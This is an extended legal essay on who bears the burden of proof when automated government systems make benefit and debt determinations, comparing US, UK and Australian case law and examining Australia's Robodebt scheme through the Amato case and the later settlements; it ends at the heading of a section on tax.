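# Who should bear the burden of proof when AI systems make consequential determinations

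## What a burden of proof is and what automation changes

A burden of proof is the legal rule that decides who loses when nobody can establish the facts. Courts developed it for lawsuits, but government agencies need something like it too, because they refuse benefits, assess tax debts and cancel visas on facts that are sometimes missing or in dispute. Software now makes many of these decisions or supplies most of the grounds for them. Both kinds of decision are automated determinations, whether or not an official signs them. One program may decide thousands of cases, so the burden of proof also affects how many of its mistakes are discovered.

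### A debt with no payslips

Suppose a woman worked shifts at a café while drawing unemployment benefit. Five years later, the benefit agency's computer compares the earnings she reported with the income her employer reported to the tax office. It finds a gap and calculates that the agency paid her $3,000 too much. She says she reported every shift. The café has closed, she threw out her payslips, and the agency never collected copies. The tax record gives only a total for the year, but her benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight.

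The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker of a fact, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a tribunal hears the case and cannot tell whether she under-reported. She owes nothing if the agency bears the burden of persuasion, but $3,000 if she bears it.

The burden of production is a lighter duty to put forward enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider an issue. It can pass between the parties during a case. If the agency has to go first and sends its figure without the tax record behind it, the claim may fail before anyone weighs the evidence. Once the agency sends the record, the burden of production may pass to her, and she may be able to meet it with her own account of her shifts or a series of bank deposits.

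The standard of proof, which is separate from the burden, is how convinced the decision-maker must be. If the tribunal thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she under-reported, the agency has proved the debt under a "more likely than not" standard, but not if the statute requires "clear and convincing" evidence.

A presumption treats a fact as established until the other side produces evidence against it. English common law, for example, long presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it had not. If the law presumes that the café's tax return is right and that it paid the worker evenly through the year, the agency wins on the missing payslips unless she produces evidence against the presumption. How much that evidence helps her depends on the presumption. The insurance firm American Equity Underwriters notes that the presumptions in the US compensation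 statute for dockworkers shift only the burden of production, so the worker still has to persuade the judge.

The last element is the default, the outcome when a person does not reply or evidence is missing. Suppose an agency sends a woman a letter about a possible $3,000 debt, but it goes to an old address. If the agency's rules impose the debt after 28 days without a reply, she owes the money even though nobody has weighed any evidence, regardless of who would have borne the burden of persuasion at a hearing.

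### From the agency to the court

At the first stage, the claimant faces no opposing party. An official gathers the facts and must be satisfied that the statute's conditions for using the power are met. Here, the condition is that the agency paid the claimant more than the law allowed. When the determination is automated, the program's output may be the only information the official has.

The next stage is internal review, in which another official at the same agency considers the same question. Formally, no one has to prove anything new. In practice, a reviewer who has only the first decision and a letter of complaint will expect the complainant to give a reason to change the decision, and a reviewer who reruns the program will get the same figure.

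A tribunal is the first decision-maker outside the agency. Some tribunals decide the case afresh, while others hold a hearing at which one side formally bears the burden of persuasion. A court comes last and has a narrower role. The person who goes to court must usually show that the tribunal or agency made a legal mistake, and the judges leave most findings of fact alone. When US federal courts review a benefits decision, they generally ask only whether substantial evidence supports it.

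The Federal Court of Australia's *Brackenreg v Comcare* (2010) shows how long challenging a determination can take. Deborah Brackenreg hurt her neck in a car accident on the way to work in 1984. In June 2003 Comcare, the body that pays workers' compensation to Australian federal employees, decided that the effects of the injury had ended. An internal review upheld the decision that September, and a tribunal did the same in 2005. After a settlement and a new round of decisions, a judge dismissed her appeal in 2010. She could appeal to the court only on questions of law. Whether the burden was put on the wrong party is a question of law, so courts that will not reopen the facts have still produced the leading cases on who must prove them.

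### The American starting rule

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how US federal agencies decide cases, places the "burden of proof" on the "proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute says otherwise. The U.S. Supreme Court considered what "burden of proof" means in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994).

For years the Department of Labor applied a "true doubt" rule, under which a claimant won if the evidence was evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, won black lung benefits that way. So did the widow of Michael Santoro, a dock employee who injured his back and neck at work, learned within months that he had cancer, and died soon after. In both cases the judge found each side's evidence equally convincing. The Department argued that "burden of proof" in the 1946 Act meant only the burden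 of production. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, because lawyers in 1946 used the phrase to mean the burden of persuasion. A claimant who asks for benefits must therefore lose a tie. The majority added that the Department's reading would let each agency choose who bore the burden, which would defeat the Act's aim of uniform procedure. The Santoro claim went back for a new decision, and the widow lost because the evidence was at best in balance, American Equity Underwriters reports.

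A smaller part of the opinion is useful to anyone drafting a rule. The Department also relied on its own regulation, which gave claimants "the benefit of all reasonable doubt". The justices found those words too vague to displace the statute because they did not mention burdens of proof. They did not decide whether a clearer regulation could have displaced the statute.

Eleven years later, in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a statute in which Congress had not assigned the burden of persuasion. The case concerned Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities whose parents thought the school district's education plan for him was inadequate. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. After a trial court placed the burden on the district, the administrative judge reconsidered, found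 the evidence in balance, and therefore ruled for the parents.

The majority put the burden on the party seeking relief, in this case the parents, as courts ordinarily do. The parents' best argument was that a person should not have to prove facts that only the other side knows. The majority did not reject that idea outright, but answered that Congress had already dealt with the imbalance by letting parents inspect every school record on their child, obtain an independent evaluation at public expense, and recover their lawyers' fees if they won. Without those protections, much of the majority's answer would no longer hold.

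Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the district should have to justify its own plan because it had the information and expertise, and because the burden would push it to plan better. She pointed out that the district offered Brian a suitable placement only after the trial court had put the burden on it. That is one case, and the majority replied that spending money on defending plans leaves less for teaching. Justice Stevens joined the majority partly because he would presume that school officials do their job properly. His reason is close to the presumption of regularity, the courts' assumption that officials have done their duty properly unless there is evidence that they have not.

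When an agency can act first, it can be unclear who is "the party seeking relief." If the agency must ask a tribunal for an order against the café worker, the agency is seeking relief. But if the agency's letter creates the debt by itself and she has to appeal, she seems to be the one seeking it. The school district wrote the plan and the parents had to challenge it, so the parents carried the burden. An agency whose software can issue a decision in every case at once has good reason to prefer acting first and leaving the other party to appeal.

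### Tribunals with no formal burden

Australian and British benefit tribunals mostly avoid speaking of burdens of proof. They investigate, and the rules of evidence do not bind them. They still get cases in which the payslips are gone, and they have developed two ways to decide them.

The Australian approach comes from *McDonald v Director-General of Social Security* (1984), which the Federal Court quoted at length and applied in *Comcare v Nichols* (1999). The government had cancelled McDonald's invalid pension. Justice Woodward held that the tribunal steps into the official's shoes and decides afresh on the material before it. Neither side has a legal onus merely because the case is called an appeal, and the tribunal does not presume that the official was right. If the tribunal still cannot decide, it must look closely at the decision under review. If the question is whether to cancel a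 pension because circumstances have changed, a tribunal left in doubt has not reached the state of mind that the statute requires, so the pension continues. If the question is whether the person should ever have had the pension, the same doubt means that the person loses the case.

*Nichols* shows both results in one dispute. Dawn Nichols, a newsroom typist, had received weekly compensation for repetitive strain injury for eleven years when Comcare stopped it. The tribunal was satisfied that the strain injury had gone. She also had a worn neck, and after hearing her and fourteen other witnesses, four of them doctors, the tribunal could not say whether her work had contributed to it. It ruled for her because Comcare had not justified stopping the payments. The Federal Court of Australia reversed that decision. Comcare had needed the tribunal to be satisfied that the strain injury was over,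 and the tribunal was. The neck condition was in substance a new claim, so doubt about whether her work had contributed to it counted against her.

This method assigns the burden based on what the decision changes rather than who filed the appeal, so an agency has less to gain from acting first. Its weakness is that the result depends heavily on how the decision is described, and the same data can produce either "We are cancelling your payments" or "you never qualified."

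In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), the House of Lords started from what each side could have found out. Thomas Kerr, a man on benefits in Belfast, agreed to pay for the funeral of a brother he had not seen for over twenty years, and claimed a state funeral payment. The regulations excluded him if another equally close relative was not on benefits or had more savings than he did. He had a surviving brother and sister in the Belfast area but knew nothing about their finances. The department could have traced their benefit records from a name and a date of birth, but it never asked him for the dates of birth. A tribunal still put the burden of proof on Kerr and refused his claim.

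The House of Lords ordered payment. Lady Hale described benefit decisions as a joint investigation, in which the department knows what questions to ask and the claimant generally has the answers. Anything still unknown at the end should ordinarily count against whichever side did not do all it reasonably could to find it out. Lord Hope put the same idea as working rules under which claimants must supply the facts they know, but the department has to ask for them, and claimants cannot be blamed for failing to answer a question it never asked.

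When both sides have done their best and a fact remains unknown, the structure of the legislation determines who bears the burden of proof. A claimant must satisfy the basic conditions of entitlement, and the department must establish any exception it relies on. The relatives' finances were an exception, so on this ground too the department had to "bear the burden of the collective ignorance".

On this approach, the first question about the café worker is what the agency did while the payslips still existed. If it could have requested them then but ran its comparison five years later, it contributed to the gap in the evidence. That argument has limits. In *CSIS 355 2004*, decided after *Kerr*, a British Social Security Commissioner held that the department does not have to keep claim forms forever in case a claimant later wants to rely on them, and that a tribunal does not have to draw an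 inference against the department every time papers are missing.

### What due process adds

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process of law, and welfare benefits a person already receives count as property for this purpose. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged the way officials stopped their welfare, and the U.S. Supreme Court required a hearing before the payments ended. The recipient must have timely notice with detailed reasons, a chance to confront adverse witnesses, and a chance to speak to the decision-maker in person. The decision-maker must be impartial, give a reason for the decision, and indicate the evidence behind it. The Court quoted the trial court's explanation that a person on welfare is destitute, and that cutting off someone in "brutal need" without a prior hearing is unconscionable.

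In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend the right to a hearing before payments stop to disability benefits. A later hearing was enough in that case, where a beneficiary who won would receive full back payment. The decision set out three factors that courts still use to decide how much procedure is due. Courts weigh the private interest at stake, and the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it together with the probable value of additional safeguards, against the government's interest, which includes the cost of the extra procedure.

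Neither case establishes who must prove the facts. In *Schaffer* the parents tried to use the *Mathews* factors to shift the burden of persuasion. The U.S. Supreme Court said that outside criminal law, who bears that burden is normally not a constitutional question, so legislatures are mostly free to decide. The second factor still matters for automated determinations because it concerns the risk of error that a procedure creates. Evidence that a program errs in a known share of cases bears directly on that risk, even if nobody can yet identify those cases.

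Some scholars think the test leaves too much out. In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, Pasquale (2021) objects that courts applying it have often ignored how a shortened procedure affects a claimant's dignity. In all but trivial or routine cases, he would guarantee people a chance to explain themselves, a human decision-maker, an explanation and an appeal. A person could have all of these and still lose because the payslips are missing, so the guarantees do not replace a rule about the burden of proof.

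### Kinds of system

What an agency has to prove depends partly on what its software does. Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, distinguishes systems that follow human-written rules from machine-learning systems, which infer their rules from historical data.

A fixed-rule system might reduce a benefit by fifty cents for each dollar earned above a threshold. Anyone with the rule and the inputs can redo the calculation, so a dispute can only be about whether the rule matches the law and whether the inputs are right. Data matching compares records from two databases and treats a difference or a match as a sign of error, fraud or ineligibility. Ng classes welfare matching as rule-based, and the café worker's debt came from such a match. Even if the arithmetic is correct, a difference between the records may not mean she was overpaid, since they may cover different periods, or even different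 people with similar names.

A risk score is an estimate, usually from a machine-learning model, of how likely a person is to belong to some group, such as people who commit fraud. It does not show what that person earned in any fortnight, and at most it gives an official a reason to investigate. To know whether that reason is good, the agency needs to validate the system, which means testing its output against independently established correct answers. Such a test can measure the system's precision, the share of flagged people whom it flagged correctly. The rest are false flags, people whom the system wrongly marks as ineligible, indebted or dishonest.

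Language models generate text, so an agency might use one to summarise a claimant's file or draft the reasons for a decision. A model can misread a payslip or give a plausible amount that appears in no document, and it may summarise the same file differently if run twice. Whoever relies on its summary should be able to point to the page each fact came from.

Much government AI does not decide anything. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026), in *United States*, cite a federal inventory of 2,133 uses of AI at 41 agencies, and the prominent enforcement tools flag possible fraud for further review. They also find no national statute that defines automated administrative decisions. A burden rule written only for "AI" would probably not cover the café worker, because matching two databases requires no machine learning. Most of the litigation so far has concerned systems that simple.

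### What automation changes

Many of the mistakes human officials make are random. For example, a tired clerk may misread a date, or one adjudicator may be harsher than another. Ng reports that some US adjudicators grant 3 percent of claims and others 88 percent, a disparity that immigration researchers call "refugee roulette". Automation can remove much of this randomness, but it tends to leave systematic errors, which are mistakes in a system's rules, data or model that recur in every case of the same kind.

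Review catches more errors when the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the original decision-maker's. If two officials working independently each get one file in twenty wrong, both will be wrong about the same file only once in 400. If the same faulty program is run twice, the error rate is still one in twenty. Human errors can also be systematic, as when everyone follows a bad manual, but someone may read the statute and notice the mistake.

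Individual appeals also help few of the people affected. Suppose one faulty rule creates false debts for 10,000 people, and the contest rate, the share of affected people who challenge the decision, is 5 percent. Even if every challenge succeeds, only 500 people are cleared and 9,500 still have the debt. A burden of persuasion that applies only at the tribunal helps those 500. The others benefit only if the agency has to meet that burden before it sends the debt letters, or has to apply what it learns from the appeals to their cases. However, once someone finds a systematic error, a single repair to the program can prevent it in every later case, which is not possible with mistakes a clerk makes from fatigue.

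Automation also makes it easier to accuse people. An investigator used to spend hours on a file before writing to anyone, and that effort crudely filtered out weak cases. Matching software can produce another letter with almost no extra work, while answering one still takes the recipient an afternoon with old bank statements, if they exist. Michigan's unemployment agency went further with its MiDAS system, which Ng says was programmed to treat any discrepancy in the data as evidence of illegal conduct and to enter a finding automatically. It falsely accused more than 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, with an error rate of 93 percent. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which also relied on matching, raised unlawful debts on an even larger scale.

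The tie-breaking rule matters more when weak cases cost nothing to bring. Both the majority and Justice Breyer's dissent in *Schaffer* expected exact ties to be rare, which is reasonable in a hearing with ten witnesses and more than fifty exhibits. That assumption is much less safe for a five-year-old debt of $3,000, where the only evidence may be a tax total and one person's memory.

*Kerr* makes each side responsible for the facts it can best supply. The claimant can often best supply facts about wages, but the agency can best supply facts about an error in the program, because it has the code, the matching rules and the results for everyone else. The parents in *Schaffer* could at least see every record about their own child, but the café worker could read her whole file and find nothing wrong with it. The evidence that the program averages income badly is that thousands of other shift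 workers have received the same letter. Few people disputing $3,000 will start a proceeding that fully explores the algorithm and its data. Yet Pasquale quotes Coglianese and Lehr, two scholars who are broadly optimistic about automated government, as conceding that such a proceeding is probably the only meaningful way to identify these errors.

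## Benefits: who must prove entitlement, overpayment and debt

The café worker could face four different questions about one benefit, and the burden of proof differs among them. It mostly falls on her when she first claims the benefit, and when she asks the agency not to collect a debt even if she was overpaid. It mostly falls on the agency if it stops her payments or, as it does now, alleges an overpayment. An agency that handles an old overpayment like a new claim makes her prove her entitlement a second time, usually after the evidence has gone.

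### First claims

The leading American authority on new claims is the Supreme Court's decision in *Lavine v. Milne* (1976). New York refused welfare for 75 days to anyone who had quit a job to qualify for it. The state presumed that motive in anyone who applied within 75 days of quitting, unless the applicant supplied evidence to the contrary. A federal trial court struck down the presumption as irrational because hardly anyone would give up a job for benefits of about $3.10 a day plus a shelter allowance. An applicant might also wait 90 days for a decision on appeal, by which time the 75 days had passed.

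The justices reversed without dissent. Justice White wrote that the rule did not shift the burden of proof, because welfare applicants already had to prove that they met every condition, including having an innocent reason for leaving a job. New York had argued that applicants know their own motives best. The justices were willing to assume that the rule hurt honest people far more than it helped the state catch idle ones, but they left the choice of rule to New York.

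White added that the state seemed to have no incentive to refuse people wrongly, since after a successful appeal it had to make the back payments and had wasted the procedure. But this applies only to refusals that people appeal. If one in twenty wrongly refused applicants appeals, the state keeps the money it owed the other nineteen.

The UK and Australia start with similar rules on proving entitlement. Under *Kerr*, the claimant must prove the basic conditions of entitlement and the department must prove exceptions. In *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), the High Court of Australia explained that the Secretary, who heads the department, must grant a claim if satisfied that the person qualifies. An official who is left in doubt therefore refuses the claim.

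The usual justification for making the applicant prove entitlement is that she is asking for something new and knows the most about her own life. This works well for facts such as who shares her home, but badly for facts the government already holds, such as last year's wages. For those facts, the department's duty to look, imposed by *Kerr*, matters more than the formal burden.

### Ending a benefit

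Someone already on a benefit has met the conditions once and is living on the money. Brodoff (2017), in *Lifting Burdens*, writes that low-income families who lose benefits frequently face hunger, homelessness or a lack of medical care. That is a reason to make the agency justify reducing or ending the benefit.

*Goldberg* left open who has to prove what when a benefit stops. Congress addressed the question for federal disability benefits in 1984. With some exceptions, the Social Security Administration can stop paying a person on medical grounds only if substantial evidence shows that her condition has improved and that she can now work, so it cannot end her benefits on a file that contains nothing new. The statute also requires the agency to weigh the evidence neutrally, without inferring that she is still disabled because it once found her so.

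In the UK, the department can replace an existing award only if it establishes a ground for doing so under the Social Security Act 1998 and its regulations, typically a change of circumstances. In Australia, the Secretary must reduce a payment when satisfied that the current rate is too high. Under *McDonald*, a tribunal that cannot tell whether circumstances have changed leaves the pension in place.

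An agency that grants a benefit for a fixed term can escape the burden of proving that the benefit should stop. When the certification period for American food stamps ends, for example, the household has to apply again and prove that it is eligible. A legislature that wants agencies to justify stopping a benefit has to decide whether expiry counts as stopping it.

### Overpayments and waiver

The Ninth Circuit held in *McCarthy v. Apfel* (2000) that when the Social Security Administration demands money back, it must prove both that it overpaid the person and by how much. The agency is the party seeking a change, since it has already found the person entitled to benefits and paid her.

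UK law shows that what the agency must prove can matter as much as who must prove it. For older benefits, section 71 of the Social Security Administration Act 1992 lets the department recover an overpayment only if it proves both that it overpaid and that the claimant misrepresented or failed to disclose a material fact. Parliament dropped the second requirement for universal credit, the main working-age benefit. The department still has to prove the overpayment, but claimants have lost most of the protection that burden gave them, because the department can recover the money even if the mistake was its own.

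Once a debt is established, the recipient can ask the agency to waive it. In American social security law, she must show that she was without fault and that repayment would defeat the purpose of the benefit or be unfair. In the UK, waiver of a recoverable overpayment is mostly at the department's discretion, so she must persuade officials with evidence of hardship or other special reasons, and she cannot appeal a refusal to a tribunal. In Australia, officials must waive a debt that arose solely from government error if she received the money in good faith, and may waive one in special circumstances. No one bears a formal burden of proof there, but an official who remains unsure that the circumstances are special cannot waive the debt on that ground.

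It makes sense to put this burden on the recipient, because the evidence concerns her honesty and her finances, but only if the agency has proved the debt. If she says "I don't owe this," she is disputing the overpayment, and an official who responds by asking for proof of hardship has not addressed whether she owes the money.

### What Australian law required before a debt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, ran a program popularly known as Robodebt between July 2015 and November 2019. It compared tax records with the income people had reported while on benefits, and used fixed arithmetic to calculate what they owed. It involved no machine learning.

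Under Australia's Social Security Act 1991, a benefit payment becomes a debt "if, and only if" a provision of the Act makes it one. The relevant provision applies when the recipient was not entitled to the money. Entitlement to the main payments for students and unemployed people depended on income in each fortnight. So to show a debt, Centrelink had to establish what the recipient had earned in particular fortnights, often years earlier.

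An official must decide whether a debt exists before demanding repayment. This answers the argument that the recipient should lose if nobody can establish whether she was overpaid. That argument relies on *McDonald*, under which doubt about whether a person should ever have had a pension counts against her, and on the definition of an overpayment as money she should never have had.

Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), filed in the case that ended the program, traced this answer to two older decisions. In *Hangan* (1982) the department argued that such debts arose automatically, leaving no decision for a tribunal to review. The Federal Court disagreed, because officials had to determine that the conditions for a debt existed before they could recover it. In *Kalwy* (1992) the court held that the Secretary had to "demonstrate" that the man concerned had received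 the payments.

Parliament had also given the department's Secretary the power to require any employer or bank to produce relevant records. But the Secretary could demand a statement from a former recipient only about matters that had arisen in the previous 13 weeks. Victoria Legal Aid argued that the program got round this limit by asking people to account for income from years before.

### How averaging created debts

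Centrelink had compared its records with the tax office's since 2001. *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (Browne and Brumby-Rendell, 2020) explains that, before Robodebt, Centrelink wrote to the recipient when the records did not match. If the recipient could not help, it asked the employer or bank for a fortnightly breakdown of the income. Under Robodebt it stopped asking and divided the annual total evenly across the fortnights. The number of potential debts it could raise went from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week.

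Suppose a man earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$13,000 in total, then loses his job and claims benefit for the other half. He truthfully reports no income while on benefit. His employer's tax return gives the total but lists him as employed for the whole year, so averaging attributes $500 to each of the 26 fortnights. If his benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $100 a fortnight, a rule simpler than the real ones, the calculation reduces it by $200 in each of his 13 fortnights on benefit. He appears to owe $2,600 when he owes nothing.

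If the employer had recorded when the job really ended, the averaging would have stopped there and produced no debt. Averaging can also err in a recipient's favour. Under the same rule, a person on benefit throughout who earns $1,000 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose $450, but loses only $400 on the averaged figures. The big false debts appear when averaging spreads wages earned in months off benefit across months on it, which is common among students and casual workers. Browne and Brumby-Rendell report that 79 percent of the people affected by the program had been on the two main student payments or unemployment benefit.

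### Deanna Amato's debt

Deanna Amato worked for a Melbourne café throughout the 2011–12 financial year. She switched from full-time to casual work when she began studying in February, and received Austudy, a payment for adult students, from April to June. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), signed by both sides in her case, shows in unusual detail how the department turned a mismatch into a debt.

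In August 2017 the department received a tax record showing that the café had paid her $24,811 over the year. It divided this by 366 days and multiplied by 14 to get $949.05 a fortnight, almost four times her actual earnings in the relevant fortnights. It then replaced the income she had reported with this figure and calculated an overpayment of $2,924.28, which was more than the $2,882.20 in Austudy it had paid her that year. The calculation included a fortnight for which it had paid her nothing.

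The department first wrote to her about the mismatch in September 2017 and warned that it might apply the tax office's figures to her record. The letter went to a house she had left about three years earlier. She was no longer on benefits, so she had no duty to report a new address. The post office recorded the letter as delivered. The next one came back marked "return to sender", but the department kept writing to the same house.

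If a person did not reply within 28 days, a compliance officer took over and followed a written script. The officer calculated a provisional debt, checked the person's file for an explanation and tried twice to phone. The department's instructions in effect created a presumption that its own estimate was right. They let officers rely on the averaged tax data, which nobody had verified for any fortnight, but not on the income the person had reported at the time unless someone had verified it.

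In February 2018 an officer calculated Amato's provisional debt three minutes before calling her for the first time. She missed that call and another the next day. The officer wrote, "Because customer failed to answer both attempts, match data will be applied". In its defence to her lawsuit, the government argued that officers could infer from her silence that she "did not dispute" the tax figures. Victoria Legal Aid replied that she had not disputed the figures because she had never heard of them.

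The department then added a penalty of roughly 10 percent, bringing its demand to $3,215.38. The statute allowed a penalty only if the debt arose because a person refused or failed to provide legally required income information, or knowingly or recklessly gave false information. The department charged it because she had not answered letters sent five years after the payments, but her failure to answer them could not have caused an overpayment in 2012. According to Browne and Brumby-Rendell, the department added the penalty to about 72 percent of debts in the first version of the program.

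In September 2018 the government took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. Ten days later she updated her address online, but the department did not resend the letters. She learned of the debt from her accountant in January 2019. When she phoned, an officer removed the fortnight for which she had received no payment and reduced the demand to $2,754.82, but did not change the averaging.

She sued in June. In July the department finally wrote to the café and her bank, and the café replied within a week. With those records, the department found that it had overpaid her by $1.48, which it waived, and underpaid her by more than $480, but it told her only about the overpayment. The department could have got this evidence earlier by writing a letter. A rule that counted missing evidence against the side best able to get it would have made the department do so before demanding money.

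### The orders and what they decided

Amato was the second person Victoria Legal Aid had helped to sue. The first, Madeleine Masterton, had challenged a debt of $3,725.04. Centrelink cut the debt to $602.87 within a week of her filing and later to zero, and the government argued that the court had nothing left to decide. An agency can keep using a flawed method if it settles with each person who sues.

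Two weeks before Amato's hearing, Centrelink told its staff to stop raising debts based solely on averaging. On 27 November 2019 Justice Davies of the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. As quoted by Sydney Criminal Lawyers in *Robodebt is ‘Unlawful’, Federal Court rules*, the orders declared that the demand for payment "was not validly made" and that the notice used to take the refund was "not a lawfully issued notice". Browne and Brumby-Rendell explain that the demand was invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied that person that Amato owed a debt.

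Notes attached to the orders, which the parties had drafted together, explained that the averaged figure assumed she had earned the same amount every fortnight. The official had no probative material to support that assumption, and her own reports of her income were evidence against it. The conclusion that she owed the money was therefore irrational.

The penalty failed for a separate reason. *Rewinding Robodebt*, by Browne and Brumby-Rendell, quotes the government's concession that there was "not sufficient material" to support any of the conditions for it. The seizure of the refund failed because there was no valid debt to collect. The government had already repaid the refund, and Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) reports that the government also agreed to pay $92 in interest.

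Because both sides consented, the judge did not have to resolve a dispute about the burden of proof. The agreed reasons were based on a lack of evidence and did not settle how much would have been enough. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which approved a class action settlement, extended the result to everyone in the same position. Under its declarations, a debt decision was invalid if officials relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person's earnings were steady. Officials could therefore still use averaging if they had, say, a contract showing a fixed salary.

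### Had the onus really moved?

The department presented its letters as requests to explain a discrepancy between the income recipients had reported and the tax office's figure. On that view the onus had not changed, because recipients had always had to report their income and the department was giving them a chance to explain before it acted.

This is partly sound, because an agency may ask questions when two records disagree and can reasonably expect a person who holds the only payslips to look for them. In *Chaplin* the High Court also said that a recipient should not benefit from withholding information she was obliged to give.

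To decide who would get a letter, the department multiplied a person's annual income from the relevant employers by the share of the year they had spent on benefits, then compared the result with the income they had reported. For the man who earned $13,000, this calculation gave $6,500, while he had reported zero. His report was correct, and the discrepancy he had to explain came from the averaging.

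When a recipient gave no explanation, the department used to gather the evidence itself. Under the new practice, it raised a debt instead. If the burden had stayed with the department, an unanswered letter would have left it with only the evidence it had before writing. According to the agreed reasons in Amato's case, that evidence could not support a debt. The department had therefore not met even the burden of production, so Amato did not need to answer anything.

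Browne and Brumby-Rendell report that when people objected, Centrelink often repeated its demand for payslips or bank statements and said it would not reconsider without them, and many review officers kept using averaging. Only 1.1 percent of debts received a formal internal review.

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts the reversal of the onus, the averaging and the failure to apply the correct standard of proof as parts of the illegality. The consent orders, at least in the lawyers' summary, do not describe the illegality in quite those terms. But the government's reply is hard to reconcile with the orders, because a mere request for an explanation cannot turn insufficient evidence into a debt.

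### What officials knew

The government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain documents, in August 2022, and it reported in July 2023. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the Commission's central findings on legality.

In late 2014 lawyers inside the Department of Social Services advised that the statute was based on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might be inconsistent with it. Around the same time, a policy adviser warned in a note that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong. In February 2015 ministers received a briefing that the plan would need legislation. By March the proposal going to Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change. The government expected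 the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea in *Lavine* that a state gains nothing from wrong decisions.

By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had also rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The department neither applied those decisions to other people's cases nor appealed them to a court that could have settled the matter. Justice Murphy, who approved the 2021 settlement, thought that doing either could have avoided the hardship that followed.

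The tribunals had required proper evidence of a debt and ruled for the recipient when they did not find it. These rulings helped only the people who appealed, and the program continued for another two and a half years.

### The money

According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government asserted at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid about $751 million. Carney, drawing on the Royal Commission, gives higher counts of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people, but a similar total of $1.751 billion. The government withdrew the debts and promised refunds, and had returned $707.9 million by the time of the 2021 settlement. The settlement added $112 million, including legal costs, mainly in place of interest.

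The Royal Commission revealed thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had not seen, and these supported a more serious claim that public officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including up to $475 million in compensation. The government will not recover the $112 million.

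The new settlement has its own evidence rules. People who repaid a debt that was based wholly on averaging, or who paid more than a later recalculation showed they owed, can accept a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving anything. People from whom the government recovered no averaged debt, or no more than the recalculated amount, can accept $1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a compensable loss. Anyone in these groups can instead submit evidence for an individual assessment and may receive much more. Some people bereaved by deaths connected to the debts can also claim. The administrator expects to make the fixed payments by February 2027 and the rest by the end of July 2028.

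People get nothing if they answered the first letter with their own payslips or bank statements and Centrelink then calculated a debt from those documents. In 2021 Justice Murphy thought their claims were weak because the income information behind the debts was accurate. That is a reasonable view of who owed money, but it also means that an agency can use an unlawful method to obtain evidence from a recipient and still collect a debt based on that evidence.

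### After Robodebt

The most useful reform for routine cases improved the evidence without shifting the burden of proof. Since December 2020, the income test has counted wages when the employer pays them, and employers report wages to the government through payroll software as they pay them. Browne and Brumby-Rendell note that Centrelink can use those reports to fill in a recipient's income in advance. With a dated record of each payment, officials have little need to average a year's wages, though the 2020 statute allows some averaging when they cannot work out the period of employment.

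The High Court describes a six-year limit on court action to recover a debt. Victoria Legal Aid noted that no time limit applied to the recovery of these debts when Amato sued. The six years run from when an official knew, or should have known, of the circumstances behind the debt, so a payment can be much more than six years old before anyone questions it, and the café worker's payslips could by then no longer exist.

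Carney concludes that the reforms since the Royal Commission have restored adequate ways to fix individual mistakes, but have done much less about harm that a system causes to many people at once. Australia's proposed law on automated decisions is an attempt to address such harm.

Courts have also been working out what to do when the agency's evidence is good but incomplete. Matthew Chaplin worked casually at a grocery store while receiving youth allowance in 2014 and 2015, and he mistakenly reported his pay after tax instead of before tax. His payslips gave totals for Monday-to-Sunday weeks, but his benefit fortnights ran from Thursday to Wednesday, and his timesheets were unavailable. In one week he earned $473.55, but nobody could tell whether he had worked before or after the new fortnight began on Thursday.

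Chaplin argued that if officials could not tell in which fortnight he had earned the money, they could not count it at all. Justice Kennett, dissenting in the court below, agreed. He reasoned that if the law attached income to the fortnight in which a person earned it, an official who could not identify that fortnight could not be satisfied of the amount of the debt. This result normally follows when the agency bears the burden of proof.

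The High Court of Australia unanimously rejected it in June 2026, so Chaplin owed $806.16. For periods before the 2020 change, the judges read the statute as requiring officials to count income in the earliest fortnight in which they could be satisfied that the person had earned, derived or received it. Officials knew that Chaplin had received the $473.55 on 14 August 2014, so they could count it then. The judges could not accept that Parliament meant officials to ignore income they knew he had received merely because they could not tell when he had done the work.

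*Chaplin* makes it harder for a recipient to win because evidence is missing, but it does not allow officials to return to averaging. It also holds that officials may issue a debt notice only after reasonably forming the opinion, on a correct understanding of the law, that the debt exists. An official with dated payslips can form that opinion, but the café's total for the year does not show in which fortnight the worker received any of it.

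## Tax: when an assessment is presumed correct

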